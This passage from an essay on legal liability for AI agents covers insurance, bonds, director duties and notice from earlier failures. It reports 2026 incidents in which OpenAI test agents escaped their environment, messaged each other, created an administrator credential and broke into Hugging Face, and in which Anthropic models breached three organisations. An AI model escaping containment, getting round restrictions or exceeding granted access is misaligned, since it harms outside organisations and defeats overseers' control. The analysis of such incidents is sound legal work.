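Kanojia would keep limited liability and place more responsibility on directors. If an AI system did something that would have made a human officer liable, a court would presume the directors negligent unless they showed proper oversight, technical controls and risk analysis. Boards would also have to audit their algorithms. This would push directors like the wholesaler's to ask for the refused orders. But directors generally owe their duty of care to the company, so outsiders would benefit only indirectly.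 Kanojia also proposes that companies fix a capped indemnity in advance, which would leave any harm above the cap uncompensated.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that AI agents hold their own money in cryptocurrency wallets. Xu accepts that nobody can usefully sue an agent and would replace the courts with smart contracts, programs that hold a payment and release it when the agent has done the work. An agent with no assets could borrow against its reputation, a score based on past performance that would fall if it defaulted.

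Smart contracts of this kind protect the two sides of a deal, so they would not help a shopper whose address leaked. Reputation cannot compensate anyone either. An agent with an eight-week record has little reputation to lose, and because Xu's agents can create identities without anyone's approval, an agent with a ruined score could start again under a new one. Money that an agent's owner locks up in advance is better security, because a court can pay it to the victim.

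### Capital, bonds and guarantees

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses a rule that only companies with at least a certain amount of money may engage in a risky activity. The rule keeps out the companies with the least to lose, which would be the least careful. It also keeps out some that ought to operate. Suppose a start-up with €500,000 has an agent that brings in €100,000 a year and carries the same €50,000 of expected harm. Society gains from the agent even without the precaution, but a €4 million requirement would bar the start-up from using it.

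Shavell proves that the best minimum is always lower than the harm itself, because a minimum also excludes some good companies. It can be higher where companies can raise money easily, because it then excludes fewer good ones. The company also has to keep the money, since a test on the day of registration achieves little if the owners can withdraw the capital a month later. Ireland sets a minimum capital for companies that appoint restricted directors, which is a rare modern use of such a rule to protect creditors from people with a poor record.

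A bond avoids the problem of withdrawal, because a third party holds the money or promises to pay it. Many countries already require bonds from office-holders in insolvency. A regulator or a large customer could require a larger bond as an agent's authority grew. At a limit of €2,000 per order, the wholesaler's agent could commit about €300,000 before anyone noticed a problem, so a bond of that size would cover its suppliers. The harm to outsiders does not depend on the size of the orders, so a bond for their benefit should be based on which data and systems the agent can reach.

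If the parent company guaranteed the subsidiary's liabilities, the wholesaler's €6 million would be available to pay them, and the precaution would again be worth buying. Shavell's 1986 analysis supports this where the parent has assets and can control what the subsidiary does. A private guarantee normally protects only the people it names, such as the subsidiary's bank, so outsiders would need a statute requiring a guarantee that covers them. Some parents would respond by reducing their own assets, and a start-up without a parent could not get this kind of guarantee.

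### Compulsory insurance

If the law required the subsidiary to insure against the full €5 million, it would pay a fair premium of €50,000 a year. It would then use the agent only if the agent's benefits exceeded the expected harm. Whether it also took care would depend on how well the insurer could observe its precautions.

An insurer that could check whether the subsidiary had taken the precaution would charge €25,000 with it and €50,000 without it, so the subsidiary would spend €20,000 to save €25,000. An insurer that could not check would charge €50,000 either way, so the subsidiary would not take the precaution. It would have even less reason to be careful than without insurance, because the insurer would pay and the subsidiary would no longer lose its €500,000. Shavell (2005) adds that paying a premium leaves a company with less to lose, which weakens its incentive to be careful even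 when the cover is too small to save it from bankruptcy.

The table compares the subsidiary's choices, assuming strict liability and fair premiums. The average yearly cost includes the €20,000 precaution where the subsidiary takes it.

| What the law requires | Cost without the precaution | Cost with it | Does it buy the precaution? | Most that victims can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €5,000 | €22,500 | No | €500,000 |
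| A €2 million bond as well as its own €500,000 | €25,000 | €32,500 | No | €2.5 million |
| Assets of €5 million | €50,000 | €45,000 | Yes | €5 million |
| A guarantee from a parent with €6 million | €50,000 | €45,000 | Yes | €5 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check | €50,000 | €45,000 | Yes | €5 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot check | €50,000 | €70,000 | No | €5 million |

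An insurer can check much of what makes a deployer's agent dangerous. It can see whether a digital key allows the agent to delete a database, whether software blocks payments to new bank accounts, and how often the employee who approves the agent's actions catches planted errors. It cannot easily judge how a developer trained the model, so compulsory insurance is likely to work better for deployers and system providers than for developers.

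Shavell finds that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when a company's victims are its own customers, because informed customers will pay less for a risky product. Outsiders can't influence the company in this way, so they have the best claim to protection, despite Geistfeld's objection that the public may pay for the same cover twice.

Compulsory insurance also needs a liability rule behind it. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) responds to a draft report by a group advising California on advanced AI, which had suggested that insurance would make companies take account of the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold replied that if gaps in the law, safe harbours or weak enforcement keep companies from being held liable, premiums stop tracking the risk. Under negligence, for instance, a wholesaler that kept its employee's check would not be liable for the €12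 of harm per order that the check misses, so its premium would leave that harm out.

In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The proposal would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for most other losses. In the subsidiary's case, the lower cap would have left €4 million of the harm uncovered. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its 2022 liability proposal, which it later withdrew.

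### An industry pool

The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States, requires each reactor's operator to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, whoever caused it. Together these sums come to about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any further loss.

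Ten AI developers that each promised up to $1 billion could create a $10 billion fund in the same way, without setting the money aside in advance. Each would also have a reason to care how the others behaved. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they have good reason to take its findings seriously because they share the cost of accidents.

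The government licenses every reactor and knows who runs it, but anyone with a server can deploy an open AI model, so a pool is more realistic for the few developers of the most advanced models than for thousands of companies like the wholesaler. Its members would also have to be solvent when they had to contribute. Developers that had copied one another's methods might find the same flaw in their products at that time, just as they were all losing customers. Weil's objection to caps also applies to a fixed maximum contribution.

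### How an insurer prices 300 orders

An insurer asked to cover the wholesaler's agent has the same short record as its managers, but it can also look at other agents. Actuaries combine the two with a credibility formula, which Hans Bühlmann put on its modern footing in 1967:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × pool rate, where Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of orders in the agent's own record, and k is the number of orders at which its own results count as much as the pool's. Suppose comparable agents make a serious error on 1% of orders and k is 1,500. For an agent that has handled 300 orders without a serious error, Z is 300/1,800, or one-sixth. Its estimated error rate is five-sixths of 1%, or about 0.83%.

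This is the same arithmetic as the managers' Beta priors, with the insurer starting from 15 imaginary failures in 1,500 orders. Unlike the managers, who guessed, the insurer can estimate k from data, because k depends on how much the true error rates of the agents in the pool differ. A k of 1,500 at a pool rate of 1% means that those rates typically lie within about a quarter of a percentage point of the average. If they typically differed from it by a whole percentage point, k would be about 98, and the same 300 orders would lower the estimate to 0.25%.

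Suppose each mistake costs outsiders €4,000, the wholesaler is strictly liable, and the agent places 2,000 orders a year and saves €30 on each.

| The agent's record | Estimated error rate | Yearly premium, before the insurer's costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | €80,000 |
| 300 clean orders | 0.83% | €66,700 |
| 300 orders, one mistake | 0.89% | €71,100 |
| 500 clean orders | 0.75% | €60,000 |
| 3,000 clean orders | 0.33% | €26,700 |
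| 300 clean orders on an old model, each counted as a tenth | 0.98% | €78,400 |

The agent saves €60,000 a year, so it is worth insuring only after about 500 orders without a mistake. Until then, the premium would give the wholesaler a reason to keep its approval step, which would lower the error rate. But the premium is a weak penalty for a single failure, since one mistake in 300 orders raises it by less than 7%. The insurer would therefore also need conditions such as an excess, where the wholesaler pays the first part of each loss.

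Finding the 1% is harder. If the pool consists of wholesalers that use the same agent, the agents barely differ, so k is very large and the formula gives nearly all the weight to the pool. A shared flaw that has not yet appeared would then make every premium too low. If the pool consists of agents built on other models, k is smaller and the agent's own record counts for more, but that record is short.

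Pooling also protects an insurer less when its customers use the same model. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a €500,000 claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or €5 million, and the chance of 20 or more is well under 1%. If a single flaw triggers all the claims at once, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and €500 million in the other. The expected yearly cost is the same, but the insurer needs €500 million available instead of about €10 million. It can limit how many policies it sells on any one model, or pass some of the risk to a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers), but the reinsurer may be covering the same model for several insurers.

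An insurer would do better to base its pool on things that vary between deployers, such as access rights and approval rules. It can compare a thousand businesses that use one model with different controls to learn how much each control reduces losses. After a change of model, those findings would remain more useful than the old model's error rate.

### What insurers will cover

British insurers are still working out how to cover AI. According to the trade magazine Insurance Times, Paul De'Ath of the consultancy Oxbow Partners described a circular problem in which companies hold back from using AI because they fear they are not covered, while insurers lack the claims history that wider use would create. Aura Radu of the insurer CFC expected claims under such policies to keep arriving for several years. Developers often withdraw a model sooner than that, so by the time an insurer knows how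 much the claims from one model cost, it may be selling cover for its successor.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion that removes cover for almost any use of AI from directors' and professional liability policies. A wholesaler could renew its usual policy and discover only after a leak that it isn't covered because its AI agent, rather than a clerk, sent the email.

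Other insurers sell cover written for AI. Insurance Times reports that Hiscox UK has announced explicit cover for AI-related claims. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla arranged policies with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. These policies pay when a system performs worse than it did at the start, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy needs a reliable measure of the system's initial performance, which a new agent lacks. It also would not pay for the errors expected from an agent that is 95% accurate.

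The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched in 2025 to sell insurance for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. An audit tied to insurance has one advantage over the private certification in California's SB 813, because somebody on the insurer's side pays the claim if the audit passes a bad agent. This gives the auditor a reason to be careful, but only up to the limit of the cover. If a policy has a €1 million limit, the auditor has little reason to worry about the other €4 million of a €5 million loss.

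Richard Hodson of Onda, a firm that arranges cyber insurance, told Insurance Times that insurers cover companies, not tools, and that a failure by an autonomous system would resemble a professional indemnity or management liability claim more than a cyber attack. The wholesaler may therefore hold several policies that could apply, each with different exclusions and limits. Before it removes the approval step, it should ask each insurer in writing whether the policy covers orders the agent places without approval and information it discloses by accident, because a material change in how the business works could itself give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim.

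## How a system's earlier failure changes liability for the next one

Suppose the wholesaler's agent emails the delivery list to a stranger, the insurer pays the shoppers and the wholesaler keeps using the agent. Four months later, the agent sends the list to somebody else. The second leak does no more harm than the first, but the wholesaler will find it much harder to defend, because the wholesaler already knew that the agent could leak the list.

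### What the wholesaler knew

After the first leak, the wholesaler can't answer a negligence claim by arguing that nobody would expect a purchasing agent to send out addresses. Courts also consider what a business ought to have known, so a manager who never opens the agent's log does little to protect the business.

Knowing about a failure elsewhere also changes how much care is reasonable. In the earlier example, an employee's check cost €20 an order and caught 70% of mistakes, each of which cost outsiders €4,000. After 300 clean orders, the manager with no prior opinion expects an error rate of 0.33%. At that rate the check prevents about €9 of harm per order, so a reasonable business could drop it. Suppose another wholesaler, using the same agent in the same way, then reports four leaks in 300 orders. Combining the two records raises the expected rate to 0.83%, and the check would now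 prevent about €23 of harm per order. Dropping it would be careless, even though the manager's own agent has made no mistake.

### Relying on someone known to be unfit

An employer can be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or keeping an employee, separately from vicarious liability. Negligent hiring means taking on someone the employer knew, or should have known, was unfit for the job. Negligent retention means keeping an employee after learning they are unfit.

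In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), a Minnesota landlord hired an apartment manager whose criminal record included armed robbery. The manager used his passkey to enter a tenant's home and rape her. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the landlord and ruled that employers should check applicants more thoroughly when the job exposes other people to more danger. By that reasoning, an AI agent that can read shoppers' addresses needs more testing than one that can only order stationery.

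Negligent entrustment covers people who hand something dangerous to someone they know is likely to misuse it, for example by giving car keys to a drunk friend. It usually concerns physical harm and a human borrower. The doctrine could apply to a system provider that keeps supplying a powerful agent to a customer it knows has switched off every safeguard, if somebody is then injured.

Hiring and retention claims usually require the employee to have committed a wrong, which software cannot do. A court can avoid the problem by treating the agent as equipment. The claim then rests on the organisation's own carelessness, as when a warehouse keeps using a forklift after its brakes have failed. After the first leak, the wholesaler would have to find the cause, cut off the agent's access to the list and test that the fix worked, but it would not have to scrap the agent.

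### The rule for dangerous animals

Like AI systems, animals cannot commit legal wrongs. Under the common law, the owner of a normally harmless animal was strictly liable for harm from a dangerous tendency once he knew about it. In *May v Burdett* (1846), an English court let a woman recover from the owner of a monkey that had bitten her, because he had known that it bit people. She did not have to show that he had kept it carelessly. Owners of animals such as tigers were strictly liable from the start, because everyone knows tigers are dangerous.

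Despite its name, this "one free bite" rule did not require a dog to have bitten anyone before its owner had notice. Lunging at the postman could be enough. Strict liability covered only the known tendency, so if a dog known for biting tripped a cyclist, its owner was liable only if careless.

Under the rule, the wholesaler would have to pay for every leak after the first, however careful it had been. A near miss would also count as notice, for example if an employee had once stopped the agent from attaching the delivery list.

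The one-bite rule's weakness is that it is most lenient when owners know least about the dangers. A new agent has no known faults, so its first victims would have to prove negligence. Many American states, including California, have passed laws that make owners pay for a dog's first bite. AI systems make the problem worse, because a developer that releases three versions in five months could claim each time that it knew of no faults in the new version.

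### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, has proposed sorting AI systems much as the law sorted dogs and wild animals. The scheme rates each system on how dangerous it is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how far a responsible party owns and controls it. The law lecturer Jordi Weinstock, who developed the scheme with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the centre's chief AI scientist, Josh Joseph, explains it in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

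| Class | Danger | Responsible owner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock compares AI agents to animals. The victim of a dog attack can sue the dog's owner, but a wild fox or wolf has no owner to sue. To bring agents without a known owner within the rules, he suggests digital collars that identify who owns an agent. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the collar would also record the agent's permissions and capabilities. A bank's website could turn away an agent without a collar, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. For agents that nobody can trace to a human, Weinstock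 suggests legal liability like that of corporations, with insurance pools or public funds to compensate victims.

The scheme leaves out the owner's knowledge, which decided many of the old dog cases. Air Canada's chatbot would still be labelled a Pomeranian after misleading a hundred customers, unless somebody reclassified it. Danger also depends on what an agent can reach, and Weinstock accepts that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. The wholesaler's agent could therefore go from Pomeranian to pit bull as soon as someone connects it to the bank account. Each use of a model should have its own label, updated whenever its permissions or record change.

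The wolf class is the hardest to defend. Harvard Magazine describes the July attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents belonged to OpenAI, which identified itself within days. Weinstock's measure of domestication combines having an owner with being under control, and in July OpenAI's agents had an owner but were not under control. Someone who lets a tiger escape is still responsible for it. If losing control of an agent made it ownerless, the most careless owners would benefit most.

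Weinstock's better examples are agents that start other agents through thousands of layers, and agents that keep running after everyone has forgotten them. Even there, somebody started the first agent and somebody is probably paying for the computing power, but finding them is difficult. Collars would help with forgetful owners but do little about criminals, who would leave them off or forge them, so the scheme relies on websites blocking agents without a valid collar.

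Weinstock has also been studying England's Charter of the Forest of 1217, which required people living in royal forests to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot, making it harder for the dog to chase deer, or pay three shillings. The rule applied regardless of how the dog had behaved, so it is closer to an authority limit than to the rule about known biters, and it would have protected the first victim.

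### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a summary of the company's technical report, show what people at OpenAI knew beforehand.

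| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left messages for one another and reached the internet, both without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents had caused an outage, then resumed testing | Security leaders, who did not know about the message board |
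| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public, though not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated an alert about its own systems and made the connection | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part | Everyone |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions. They reported that five datasets were the only customer content the agents had accessed.

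The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that the people who restarted the tests in July did not know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes both earlier warnings.

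OpenAI withdrew the research model that had led the attack, delayed its largest training runs and postponed the release of Astra. On 3 August, two leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing (announcement in MLex, *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the research model as "released" by OpenAI, although the company had never meant it for the public.

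Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, but the state of California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

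The allegation most like negligent retention concerns an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The state alleges that an agent in a training run escaped again and contacted an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before a person stepped in.

California is suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices, so it does not have to prove negligence towards Hugging Face. The fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. A court might count them differently, and an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more.

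CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an OpenAI spokesman's claim that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but that is a poor legal defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tug owners responsible for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless. If every major lab had identified the problem, as the spokesman says, it was also foreseeable.

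### Anthropic's three incidents and the Australian websites

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

The earliest incident dated from April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day, found all three incidents by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. It published its findings on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The computer-generated summary in OECD's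 *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and reorganised.

Another company supplied the test environment, and the models mistakenly acted as if they were still in a simulation. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise about repairs, not an admission of liability. A court could still divide the blame between the two companies.

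Before 23 July, Anthropic held transcripts of the break-ins, but nobody had searched them for such incidents. Whether it should have known depends on whether a reasonable developer would have checked sooner. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. A sample of 300 would have had about a 1% chance of including even one. But developers can't rely on samples any more, because a break-in is serious and software can search transcripts with little effort.

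California's complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. That would have been after OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet and before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about the Australian incident at the time, it was on notice that its agents were getting into other people's systems, and if it found out only later, the incident is evidence of poor monitoring.

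### Who is on notice now

The developers are in the weakest position. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) would hold them responsible for their systems' known failure modes. He compares a company that has deployed an AI system to parents who have a continuing duty to supervise their child once they learn the child is bullying others online. After July, few developers could deny having the "reason to know" that would make them liable under the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act.

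Other businesses that use the same models are in a different position. In a statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, as one of those involved. A wholesaler whose agent ran on Sol could argue that OpenAI had weakened the model's safeguards for the test and that another model had led the attack. That is a good argument for ordinary purchasing, but a weaker one if the wholesaler has removed safeguards itself or sets its agent impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. A wholesaler that tells its agent to find a part at half the market price, and gives it no way to report failure, recreates some of those conditions.

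Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that because of published incidents, any deployer knows or ought to know that agents can take unauthorised and irreversible actions. Since only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, a deployer could not use an agent's unpredictability as a defence. They conclude that no responsible director could approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. They are promoting a registration system that would provide both, so they have an interest in a broad duty.

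The animal cases support the opposite conclusion, because common knowledge that some dogs bite did not make every owner strictly liable. Lowenstein Sandler takes the middle view that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

I think Blycha and colleagues are right about foreseeability, because Australian courts treat a risk as foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful. But a claimant would still have to show that the wholesaler failed to take a precaution worth its cost. News reports are probably enough to require cheap precautions, such as keeping the agent away from files it doesn't need, but they would not make it careless merely to use a purchasing agent.

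### When a new model or a new owner takes over

A developer that replaces a model remains liable for what the old one did. It is harder to say whether the old model's failures count as notice about the new one.

OpenAI's findings are a reason to think that a system's earlier failure should affect liability for the next one. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A fault in the training method can reappear in the next model trained the same way, even after the developer has withdrawn the first. OpenAI said that no model planned for release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios reports that on 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, created an administrator credential for itself in OpenAI's systems.

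However, behaviour can change sharply between versions, as it did between Sol and Astra in OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope. If an earlier version's failure counted against the next one, a developer that had fixed the fault would be treated as though it hadn't, and would have less reason to fix it. New York's courts will not infer from a dog's breed alone that its owner knew it was dangerous, but developers know far more about a new model than a dog owner knows about a puppy, because they chose its training and can test it.

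A fair rule would require developers to test each new model for its predecessor's known failures and keep the results, but would not presume that the new model shares those failures. If a developer skipped the test and the failure recurred, a court should treat the developer as having known about it. A provider that advertises the old version's successes to sell the new one should not be able to claim that the old version's failures are irrelevant.

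A company that buys another's assets, rather than its shares, usually takes on none of its liabilities unless it agreed to, the deal was really a merger, the buyer is a continuation of the seller, or the sale was a fraud on creditors. The California Supreme Court added an exception in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977). Ray had fallen from a defective ladder whose maker had sold its factory, name and goodwill and then dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders under the same name, and the court held it strictly liable for the ladder the old company had made. It reasoned that the sale had left Ray with nobody else to sue, that the buyer could spread the cost among its customers, and that it was fair for a buyer that benefited from the seller's goodwill to bear this burden too.

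If the wholesaler's system provider sold its business in the same way, the *Ray* rule would stop the business from using the sale to escape liability for its earlier failures. The seller would also bear part of the cost, because a buyer that would pay €3 million for a business with no claims would offer €2.5 million if it expected €500,000 in claims.

Most American states have rejected the *Ray* rule, partly because the buyer did nothing wrong. For an agent with a short record, the strongest objection is that nobody can estimate the claims. A buyer that cannot tell whether claims will come to €50,000 or €5 million may abandon the purchase, and the people who understand the agent's faults will then find other jobs. The rule would also matter less for agents than for ladders. A buyer that keeps the agent running on its own servers becomes the system provider and is liable for its own carelessness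 from then on. The *Ray* rule would add liability only for harm done before the sale, or by copies already running on customers' machines.

### Why a company might not report a failure

If knowing about a failure increases liability, companies have a reason not to look for failures and not to disclose the ones they find. Suppose disclosing a break-in would cost a developer €1 million in claims and lost sales, and there is a 20% chance that somebody would discover it anyway. Staying silent is cheaper on average unless being caught would cost more than €5 million. Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses would make disclosure more expensive.

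The events of July show how much others gain when a developer discloses its failures. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic was searching its own transcripts, and it found break-ins that two of the three victims had missed. But IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, while telling investigators of more than 80. California now quotes the larger number against OpenAI. A developer that counted only confirmed break-ins would have reported fewer and looked safer. California responds that OpenAI gave the figure under investigation and withheld the details.

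Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine or suspend them for it, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A 2005 American law similarly protects reports that hospitals make to specialist safety organisations, but patients who sue can still obtain their medical records.

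An AI scheme could follow the hospital model by keeping the report out of court and leaving the agent's logs available to victims. It should not let a developer hide a break-in from the affected organisation, which may need to change its passwords that day. A developer that files a report should still be treated as knowing about the failure, or the scheme would let it treat a repeat as a first failure. Other developers would also be on notice of anything they could read in the shared database, which is a good reason to have one.

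Courts already give some protection to defendants who make repairs. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective, and most states have a similar rule. For example, PocketOS could not use the delay that Railway later added to prove that Railway had been careless, but could use it to show that a delay was possible if Railway denied this.

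The rule protects only measures taken after the harm in dispute. OpenAI's security work of early July came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the rule would not exclude it as evidence in a case about that attack. Courts have also often admitted internal investigation reports, because a report is not itself a repair. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to fix the fault and write down as little as possible about why.

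The wholesaler can create the same problem inside its own office. If its agent's limit falls automatically after each serious error, a manager who wants a high limit has a reason to call serious errors minor. Someone outside the purchasing team should count the serious errors, and an employee who reports a mistake should not be penalised for it.

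## What happens to managers whose company failed

Suppose the agent in the wholesaler's €500,000 subsidiary exposes every shopper's records and causes €5 million of harm. The subsidiary goes into liquidation, and the shoppers recover at most a tenth of what they lost. Its directors had removed the approval step after eight weeks because 300 orders had gone through without a problem. They now want to start another company and sell purchasing agents to retailers.

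Under company law, managers of a failed company may have to pay money, stay out of company management for some years, or accept conditions on their return, depending on the country and how badly they behaved. This section assumes for now that the subsidiary is English.

### Carrying on after hope has gone

Directors do not normally pay a failed company's debts. Section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986 makes an exception for wrongful trading. The liquidator must show that a director knew, or ought to have concluded, that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration. The court can then order the director to contribute to the company's assets, unless he took "every step" he ought to have taken to minimise creditors' losses. Alexander, Stonefrost and Willson, in *Magnum Opus on Wrongful Trading and Misfeasance*, explain that directors must prove this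 defence and that courts set a high standard for it.

Under section 214, the most a court can order a director to pay is the increase in the company's shortfall after the director should have realised that the company could not be saved. The leak leaves the subsidiary €4.5 million short. If the directors keep trading for three months after they should have realised this, and the shortfall reaches €4.8 million, they can owe at most €300,000. Section 214 does not cover their decision to remove the approval step, because the company was solvent at the time. To make them pay for the leak, the liquidator would have to show that they breached their ordinary duty of care by trusting the agent. But if they kept the agent running after the leak and it exposed a second set of records, the resulting losses would add to the shortfall and could raise the maximum to several times €300,000.

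The test of what a director ought to have known applies readily to work given to AI. The court considers what a reasonably diligent person would have known, given the skills expected in that job and any extra skills the director has. It counts tasks that the company entrusted to the director even if he never did them, so a finance director who leaves the cash forecasts to an AI agent must still meet the standard of a finance director. The court can also consider documents that a diligent director could have obtained, such as an agent's unread log. Directors may keep trading through losses if they have a rational basis for expecting a recovery, but a forecast from a system that has been forecasting for only eight weeks is a weak basis unless somebody has checked it against the bank statements.

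These rules can't influence the agent, which has no money to contribute and nothing to fear. The "every step" defence could still be a useful model for dealing with whoever runs an agent after a serious failure. To keep its agent in service, a deployer would have to prove that it had cut off the agent's access, warned the people affected and fixed the fault, whereas under ordinary negligence the victims have to prove that it did not.

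### When creditors' interests start to count

Directors must normally promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA* (2022), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that this duty includes considering creditors' interests as insolvency approaches. In 2009, a company called AWA had paid a €135 million dividend to Sequana, its only shareholder. AWA was solvent at the time but faced pollution claims of uncertain size, and it went into insolvent administration almost ten years later.

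The court rejected the claim against AWA's directors because a real risk of insolvency is not enough to change their duty. The duty changes when directors know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or close to it, or that insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. They must then balance creditors' interests against shareholders', giving creditors more weight as the company's position worsens. Once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, creditors' interests come first.

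Nobody knows how much an unproven agent will end up costing the company, or when, and the same was true of AWA's pollution claims. With a 1% chance each year of a €5 million leak, the subsidiary's insolvency is a real risk but far from probable. Its directors could pay its profits to the wholesaler as dividends every year without considering the shoppers, who are not yet creditors anyway. An English court did hold Sequana liable under another rule, against transactions meant to put assets beyond creditors' reach, but a liquidator using that rule has to prove the transaction had that purpose.

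After a leak the duty would apply, but it protects creditors as a whole, so the directors would not have to favour the shoppers over the bank.

### BHS

The BHS judgments of 2024 show how much directors can owe. In March 2015, a company led by Dominic Chappell bought BHS, a British department store chain, for £1. Gatehouse Chambers' *Directors Duties After The BHS Decisions* (2024) describes him as a former racing driver who had been bankrupt three times and had no retail experience. BHS collapsed in April 2016 with debts of more than £1 billion, and some 11,000 people lost their jobs.

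The liquidators sued Chappell and two fellow directors, Lennart Henningson and Dominic Chandler, and proposed six dates by which the directors should have known that BHS would fail. In June 2024, Mr Justice Leech rejected the first five and accepted the last, 8 September 2015. He ordered Henningson and Chandler to contribute £6.5 million each for wrongful trading, and later ordered Chappell to contribute £21.5 million. Peters & Peters, a law firm, calls the wrongful trading award the largest an English court has made.

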